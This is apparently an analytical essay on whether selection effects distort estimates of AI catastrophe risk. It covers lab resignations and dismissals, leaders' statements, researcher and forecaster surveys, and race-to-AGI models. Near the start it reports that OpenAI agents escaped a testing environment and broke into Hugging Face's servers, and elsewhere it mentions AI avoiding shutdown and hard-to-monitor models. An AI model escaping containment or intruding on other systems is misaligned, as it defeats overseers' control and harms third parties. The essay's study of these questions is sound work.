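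The resignations later that year were more directly about catastrophe. They came after OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton expects much worse incidents unless the industry gives safety more weight, and thinks that AI built in the next few years could permanently disempower humanity. He did not single out Anthropic, but said it was partly luck that the company had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

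Coxon, who had worked on the early stage of training AI models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

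Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Amodei then published a plan to keep building, and concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts.

Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a different complaint in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He argued that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and should work with the rigour of nuclear power plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson objected that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. A company can reasonably favour the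 method when its mistakes are small and it learns from them. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

The people who resigned in the autumn seem to have been more worried than the staff who stayed, so their departure probably lowered the labs' average risk estimate. It is less clear that they were more worried than the colleagues who stayed on the safety teams. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, endorsed Coxon's warning and kept his job. He and Coxon seem to disagree mainly about whether a worried person does more good inside the company. If their case is typical, the people who stay at Anthropic are selected for being willing to take part in what they know is a gamble, and much less for thinking the risk is low.

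### Dismissals at OpenAI

leogao's comments, which date from 2025, were reassuring about dismissals. Apart from one case with complicated circumstances, OpenAI did not really fire people for caring about extinction. The few other incidents were hard to interpret and not far from what one would expect by chance. Most worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy and chose to go.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a harmless safety document with outside researchers, and that a memo he had sent to the board about poor security was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for raising concerns.

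In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more people from its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. OpenAI initially said in a statement to CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

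The three researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied having told the press about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's newest models, and said that their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
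- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive "within minutes".
- Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

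OpenAI rejected this. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' safety work and told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken. No outside review appears to have tested either account. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included placing independent safety auditors inside the company.

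Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared. But the dismissals could help select for people with low risk estimates even if OpenAI's account is accurate. People who work on catastrophic risks have unusually strong reasons to talk to outside evaluators, so they will break a strict confidentiality rule more often than engineers who improve a product. The disputes over Aschenbrenner and Korbak both concerned outside contacts of this kind. The rule may still be sensible, because a company that ignored leaks by its safety staff would struggle to protect confidential information.

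The effect on people who remain is easier to predict. Fear would lead them to filter what they report. The letter described former colleagues as afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Morrison and Milliken's account of silence suggests that such fear can spread even if colleagues have misunderstood the case.

### Promotion and seniority

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote after Coxon's resignation that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was speaking for himself, not Anthropic. If labs promoted the least worried people, senior staff should be less worried than juniors. Marks added that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable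 way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger's example supports Marks. He is Anthropic's head of alignment science, so judging this risk is part of his job. He wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Benton, who worked under him, says Hubinger is sincere and points out that he had worked on the problem for almost a decade, since before anyone made money from language models.

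These statements do not show that promotion itself favours worried people. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and its first employees were probably more worried than its later ones. Suppose half of a lab's first 100 staff put the risk of a catastrophe at 15% and half put it at 35%, while the next 900 all put it at 5%. The lab fills 50 senior posts from the first 100, choosing 40 of the less worried and 10 of the more worried. Senior staff then give an average estimate of 19%, about three times the 6% average among everyone else, even though the lab favoured less worried candidates by four to one.

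Whatever the cause, Marks's observation contradicts the hypothesis's most important conclusion, that the least worried people in a lab make the decisions. At Anthropic, the decision-makers seem to be more worried than their juniors. Marks wrote about AI developers in general, but he is best placed to know about his own company, and OpenAI may be different. Its chief scientist, its head of alignment and its adviser on AGI readiness all left in 2024.

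leogao's description of promotion at OpenAI does not mention risk estimates at all. People get promoted and receive more resources if their work is obviously useful to the company, which leogao considers understandable, since a company that did otherwise would fail. Safety research does much better if it also improves a model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product that millions of people use. leogao thinks this is why so much work on "alignment" concerns current models and not AGI. A system like this could advance people who focus on near-term problems, and they may well have lower estimates of long-term risk, even if no manager ever asks for a number.

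### What the leaders have said

Several leading labs had founders who said AI was dangerous. Elon Musk, who called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, who had published his own warning shortly before. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". So it is hard to argue that the industry selected founders who had never thought about the danger.

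Amodei's stated estimate has stayed fairly steady. In 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and his later figure was 25%. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave 5%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has avoided giving a number but said in 2025 that the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

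Altman's tone has varied more. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) was largely hopeful about a world with superintelligence. In autumn 2026 he and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. Bengio, who also spoke, describes their speeches as very similar to his own call to slow down. Musk became more hopeful after he founded his own lab, xAI, in 2023. By 2025 he thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be.

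In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "pretty irresponsible" to spread doomsday scenarios about AI, but in 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. That year he hired Alexandr Wang to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. A few months earlier Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which treats a race for superintelligence as a danger to national security. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that societies must find a way to contain AI and might fail. He now leads AI at Microsoft, where in 2025 he announced plans for a "humanist superintelligence" that would remain under human control.

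Taken at face value, this record counts against the hypothesis. Most of the leaders describe a serious risk, and Zuckerberg, who was the most dismissive, has become less so. Musk has moved most clearly in the other direction, but he did so while building his own lab, so his change looks more like motivated reasoning or a knowing gamble than selection.

However, what people say publicly about AI risk may differ from what they believe. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish what people say in public, what they tell themselves, and what they actually expect to happen to them. They discuss a remark that AI will most likely end the world, but that there will be great companies in the meantime. They find no grief or horror in it, and suspect that people who talk like this don't actually expect the world to end. They treat Amodei's calm about odds of 10% to 25% as a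 sign that the field has grown used to extreme risk, and note that bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. That difference in standards is real, but a lack of visible distress is weak evidence of disbelief, since surgeons calmly discuss operations that kill one patient in five.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody who truly understood the threat founded a lab. They have some direct evidence for this, since they say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand. But their argument would be circular if they took founding a lab as proof of not having understood. A founder who thought the risk was 25%, and that it would be 30% if a rival got there first, would have understood the threat and started a company anyway.

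### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A lab's directors can overrule its chief executive, at least formally. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever led the effort, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, voted with him. The board soon appointed Emmett Shear interim chief executive. He had said that year that his p(doom) was between 5% and 50%, and that he favoured slowing AI development.

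More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, replacing Shear, who had been in charge for about three days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, leaving only one of the four directors who had voted against Altman.

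The board clearly lost the contest for control. It had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but could not use it against the wishes of almost the entire staff and the main investor. This was a very direct form of selection, because the people who decided to remove him then had no say in later decisions.

It is less clear that they lost because they were worried about AI. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the breakdown of trust may have been partly about safety. Staff also had reasons to support Altman that were unrelated to risk estimates. Many liked working for him,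 and they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The number of signatories later passed 1,300 and, Nolan reports, included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

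The letter is evidence that selection has left more than a handful of worried people in the labs. It is compatible with leogao's impression that most OpenAI staff are unworried, since 1,300 signatures would come from only one in ten employees if the labs employed 13,000 people. Some who did not sign will have shared the concern but disliked the remedy or feared for their careers. Someone with a fairly low risk estimate could also sign, because tools for slowing down are useful insurance even to a person who doubts they will be needed.

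The letter also affects how one reads the dismissals at OpenAI. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all posted in September in support of pacing AI development or about safety concerns more generally, but so had many others. If OpenAI dismissed people simply for holding such views, it could have dismissed many more. A general purge of worried staff is therefore unlikely, though OpenAI may still be less tolerant of worried people who deal with outside evaluators.

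### Should worried people leave?

On 8 October 2026, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, Bengio asked staff who truly prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. He thinks the labs' safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China. He also rejects each company's belief that it alone would use such AI morally, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely.

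Bengio uses his own history of motivated reasoning in his argument because some of the labs' staff may be reasoning in the same way. The release of ChatGPT made the conflict too great for him to ignore, and he turned to work on reducing the risks. His example gives staff good reason to examine why they stay, but it cannot show that their reasons are bad. Bengio grants that there are "real reasons to continue", including access to far more information and resources than the public has. He also has an interest in persuading staff to leave, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and his letter invites people to join it and similar organisations.

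The main argument for staying is that somebody else would take the job. Benton describes former colleagues at AI companies who feel trapped, because if they stop, "less conscientious people" will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. If worried staff followed Bengio's advice, their departure would cause the selection that the hypothesis describes. In the earlier example of a lab of 100, if the twenty most worried people all left and their replacements resembled the remaining eighty, the lab's average risk estimate would halve to 5%.

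Losing the twenty could be dangerous if managers had listened to them. If not, the lab would behave much as before, but without the reassurance that their presence gives to customers, recruits and regulators. Coxon's description of Anthropic is closer to the second case. In a statement to *Time* that Bengio quotes, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible.

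An engineer who makes models more powerful can use the replacement argument to say that staying does little harm, because someone else would do the same work. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher does little good by staying if their replacement would be nearly as good. The case for staying is strongest for people whose replacements would be much less careful, so it relies on the labs' pool of recruits already being less worried. leogao's account suggests that this is true of OpenAI.

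A commenter under Kovařík's essay gave a broader defence of staying. A worried employee may think that a successful company can press for good policies and adopt cheap safety measures that a rival would not bother with. The commenter thought this sensible if the company really would use its power well, but was worried that people at so many companies believed theirs would. Van den Steen's model predicts this widespread confidence in one's own company.

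People who leave can still influence the labs. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days, according to paddo, and Amodei answered them publicly. Benton chose METR because he wants to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. But METR gets only as much access to a lab as the lab allows, and Korbak, Balesni and Wang feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify restricting or ending that access.

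## Are estimates from outside the labs selected too?

The people who warn about AI from outside the labs also chose their work. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely has little reason to join an organisation devoted to preventing it, and a member who stops worrying has little reason to stay. AI safety organisations may therefore attract and keep people with high risk estimates, just as labs may attract and keep people with low ones.

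### Who ends up in AI safety work

The blogger titotal suggests that people with high estimates tend to spend time together and recruit more actively, while people with low estimates may get annoyed and leave organisations where high estimates are common. Nuño Sempere, who is uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, thinks selection also affects which arguments people discover and pass on. If worried people do most of the research, the arguments for high risk will be better developed than the arguments against it.

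Groups that form around AI risk give high estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked them how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, and none went below 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar pattern at Harvard, where the audience's median was about 50% before the event began, compared with 5% for AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of that gap.

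These figures don't show whether people study AI risk because they are worried or become worried by studying it. Nobody appears to have tracked the staff of AI safety organisations over time, so the evidence on who leaves them is no better than it is for the labs.

Safety researchers also have a motive to believe in the danger, since their jobs and status depend on it, while lab staff have a motive to doubt it. An engineer who mainly wanted money would do better at a lab. An argument from incentives applies equally to both groups, so it cannot show whose estimates are further from the truth.

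### What AI researchers in general think

Most AI researchers work neither on safety nor at a frontier lab, so their views should be less strongly selected. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In 2022, 738 researchers who had published at two leading conferences took part, 17% of those contacted. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in six conferences and journals took part, a response rate of 15%.

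Both surveys asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In both years, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

The surveys offer only a rough breakdown by employer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), the median estimates in 2023 were at least 5% among researchers in both industry and academia. "Industry" includes thousands of people who have never worked at a frontier lab, and no large survey appears to report figures for frontier lab staff separately. Seniority made little difference to the estimates, so Samuel Marks's observation that senior staff are more worried may not hold outside the labs.

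In a more recent survey, a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, in industry and academia alike. Responsible AI UK adds that another 4% named the control of AI or its alignment with human values, while malicious use came first with 11%. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which they regard as certain.

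Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts judged that AI had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years. The study counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and one very destructive cyberattack might cause losses that large. The participants were specialists in AI risk from companies, universities, governments and community groups, so they may also have been more worried than AI researchers in general.

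*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Some low estimates may therefore come from people who have never examined the case for a high one. In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates. Thinking about it may have raised their estimates, or people who were already more worried may have chosen to think about it more.

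### Criticisms of the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, 2024) that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required people to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven answered the questions but later regretted it because they did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Others objected that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

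How a question is asked affects the answers. In 2023, one randomly assigned group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one way the first outcome could happen. In a different study, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant a tiny number when they wrote 5%, since people who meant that could have written 0% or 1%. Even so, the 5% median is better read as evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than as a measurement of the danger.

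The low response rate would matter if worried people were much more likely to take part. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If such people were three times as likely as others to answer, they would make up 32% of everyone invited, and the median estimate for that whole group would be below 5%.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the bias was so large. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, participants were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman machines. Respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about these effects gave the same median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result, though it also means that many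 answers were first impressions.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the surveys left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors may care more about present harms. She also suspected that busy senior researchers ignore survey invitations, as she had done. The second concern is less serious if, as Grace and colleagues found, seniority has little effect on the estimates.

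Nonresponse may be a larger problem for the University College London survey. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%, and it is just as hard to know whether the 96% who didn't respond would have answered differently.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions on many subjects. Their reputation doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous, which makes them a useful comparison. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for AI causing human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that AI experts gave 3% and 15 specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. The specialists gave the highest figure, which fits the mirror-image hypothesis, but with only 15 of them, the gap between 3% and 4.75% could easily be chance.

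The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why the groups disagreed. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts, who therefore came from a fairly narrow circle. Some of the people who recommended them worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

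The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the debate. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments probably does not explain why they still disagreed.

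The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

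The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Evidence by 2030 seemed unlikely to settle the disagreement, since participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap. Still, the sceptics said they would revise their estimates if an evaluator such as METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

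Past accuracy does not yet show whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored forecasts on the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters only 9.7%. But the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and accuracy had no significant correlation with long-term risk estimates.

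Always predicting no change did better than the individual forecasters, which suggests that superforecasters may be selected too. If people who expect little change usually score well on short-term questions, that habit can help someone become a superforecaster, and it would also lead them to give a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

By 2026 superforecasters were no longer always more sceptical than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years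 earlier than experts did.

The experts' median estimate was a 2% chance of AI killing over 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. A large part of the disagreement about risk could therefore come from disagreement about how capable AI will become.

### Does ranking threats exaggerate the worst one?

In June 2026 titotal argued that even unbiased researchers would greatly overestimate the largest threat to humanity. The optimizer's curse makes the top-ranked option look more extreme than it is, and titotal applied this to lists of possible catastrophes.

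The model has three steps:

1. It draws true probabilities of extinction for 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which small values are far more common than large ones. The minimum is one in ten million, and a probability ten times as high is ten times as rare.
2. It multiplies each probability by a random error. About two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, and overestimates are as likely as underestimates.
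3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the truth.

Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of ending humanity, but the true figure was 0.00002%. With ten threats instead of 100, the factor fell to about 1,000. Smaller errors also reduced the overestimate, by about a hundredfold if estimates were typically within a factor of ten of the true risk.

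The curse also inflates estimates of speculative threats more than estimates of well-understood ones. When titotal gave half the threats larger errors, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. On this view, AI might outrank nuclear war partly because people know so little about AI.

Critics replied that most of the model's conclusion is built into its assumptions. Under titotal's power law, the chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about 0.1%. Anyone who starts from that assumption will conclude that an estimate of 5% is mistaken. The overestimate also depends on the true risk. If the true risk is 10%, nobody can overestimate it by more than a factor of ten, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. titotal acknowledges that the power law is the weakest part of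 the model and that nobody can check it, since extinction has never happened.

The critics also point out that nobody in the model learns anything after making the first estimate, whereas real researchers can test AI systems for dangerous abilities and change their minds. They add that several people independently identified AI as a danger before anyone ranked it against other threats. titotal replies that the field is closely knit, so an early overestimate could have spread through it.

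Evidence about how the concern spread would help settle this. Hinton and Bengio became concerned after long careers in AI research, which makes it less likely that the concern has a single source, although both had met the same arguments as everyone else. Even in titotal's model, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best single one to work on if all the estimates are equally uncertain. So the curse is a reason to lower the estimate for AI by an unknown amount, and a weaker reason to stop working on the problem.

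### Is talk of danger good for business?

Some critics think labs exaggerate the danger. A product that could end the world must be very powerful, which may impress investors, and rules written to prevent such a disaster could burden small competitors more than large ones. If these critics are right, lab leaders claim more worry than they feel.

Leaders of the richest technology companies mostly played down the risk of extinction, which they would be unlikely to do if talking about it were an industry strategy. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical,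 chose "more hysterical". There were exceptions, such as Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Altman sounded less alarmed as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct."

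This record is strong evidence against an industry-wide plan to spread fear, but weaker evidence about a new lab with no product. OpenAI may well have gained recruits and donors in 2015 by presenting itself as the safe alternative, then found that message inconvenient once it had customers and regulators to reassure. Warnings can also be both sincere and profitable. The same caution applies to reassurance, since Nvidia and Microsoft had a lot to lose if the public became afraid of AI.

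### How to weigh what selected people say

Averaging the labs' estimates with their critics' usually won't cancel out the biases. Suppose many people study AI, and their estimates are right on average but vary, with the same spread in log-odds as in the earlier example of five labs. Suppose also that everyone who puts the risk of catastrophe below 20% joins a lab, and everyone else becomes a critic. The table shows what a listener would hear if the true risk were 10% or 2%.

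| | True risk 10% | True risk 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Typical estimate at the labs | 7% | 2% |
| Typical estimate among critics | 31% | 26% |
| Simple average of the two | 19% | 14% |
| Share of people who become critics | 21% | 0.6% |

The simple average is nearly twice the true risk in the first case and seven times the true risk in the second. It gives both groups equal weight even though one is much larger, and the two biases differ in size. With a different dividing line, the average could be too low. Weighting each group by its size would correct the average here, but in reality most people who study AI join neither group.

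The critics' typical estimate also hardly changes when the true risk falls by four-fifths, because nobody with a low estimate becomes a critic, but the number of critics changes a lot. So when a listener knows that a group admits only worried people, the number of well-informed people who joined is better evidence than their average estimate. In practice, money and publicity also affect how many people join, so the number needs to be compared with those in similar fields.

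How much one speaker's statement should change a listener's estimate depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if the risk were high, compared with if the risk were low. Suppose the head of a safety organisation would give a public warning with a probability of 95% if the risk were high and 90% if it were low. A listener who had thought high and low risk equally likely should then raise their probability of high risk only from 50% to 51%. If a randomly chosen lab engineer would give the same warning with probabilities of 15% and 5%, the listener should move from 50% to 75%.

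The engineers whose warnings make the news are not a random sample. If about 50 people in a lab of 1,000 would give a warning even when the risk was low, hearing from one of them is almost no evidence that the risk is high. Hearing from 150 would be strong evidence if they had reached their views independently. The same reasoning applies to a critic or safety researcher who concludes that the danger is small.

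A change in a group's estimate can be easier to interpret than the estimate itself, because a constant bias affects the earlier and later figures alike. The comparison works only if the group's membership stays much the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, but the organisers also added four conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else, so the new venues probably did not cause the fall.

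## Does competition between labs favour the lowest estimate?

Benton argues that competition makes even worried labs neglect safety. If so, reckless behaviour by labs is not by itself evidence that the market favours low risk estimates. Evidence of that would be labs with low estimates doing better than worried labs under the same pressure.

### A race between teams that know the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

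A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

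s = μ/(en)

If this value is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the chance to 60% with five teams and to zero with two.

Knowing more about the competition usually makes this race more dangerous. If capability matters more (*μ* = 2), two teams with full enmity take every precaution as long as neither knows anything about who is ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners to catch up, and the chance of disaster is 33%. If both teams' capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead, and the chance rises to 42%.

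Every team in this model knows how dangerous its own AI is, so the teams race knowing the risk. Replacing their leaders with equally well-informed people would change nothing.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

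They also find a critical market size, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it. Firms in these larger markets race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

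A simplified example shows how a firm's risk estimate affects this decision. Suppose five equal firms are racing, and taking part costs each of them 1. The winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, every firm loses 50, including any that dropped out. A firm that puts the risk at 30% expects winning to be worth −8 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50) and a rival's win to be worth −15 (−0.3 × 50). Winning is therefore better by 7, so a one-in-five chance of it is worth 1.4, which is more than the cost of taking part.

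A firm in this example considers AGI worth having only if it puts the risk below about 17%. If its estimate is between 17% and 50%, it would rather nobody built AGI, but it races anyway. Above 50% it drops out, because its chance of winning a usable prize is too small to justify the cost. Competition therefore removes only firms with very high estimates. When one of them leaves, the others' chances of winning improve, and the threshold for dropping out rises to 60%.

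This argument assumes that the danger stays the same if one firm leaves. If leaving cut the risk from 30% to 29%, the firm would avoid 0.5 in expected losses and give up a gain of only 0.4 after costs, so it should drop out. A worried lab's decision can therefore depend less on how dangerous it thinks AI is than on whether it thinks its own restraint would make any difference. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect restraint to make some difference, because competitors should slow down when a firm credibly commits to a slower, safer course.

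Their model could also explain why some leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building it. Rules that applied to every firm would relieve them all of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a firm may want such rules out of self-interest. A leader who asks for them might be sincere about the danger, but the request does not prove unusual concern for the public.

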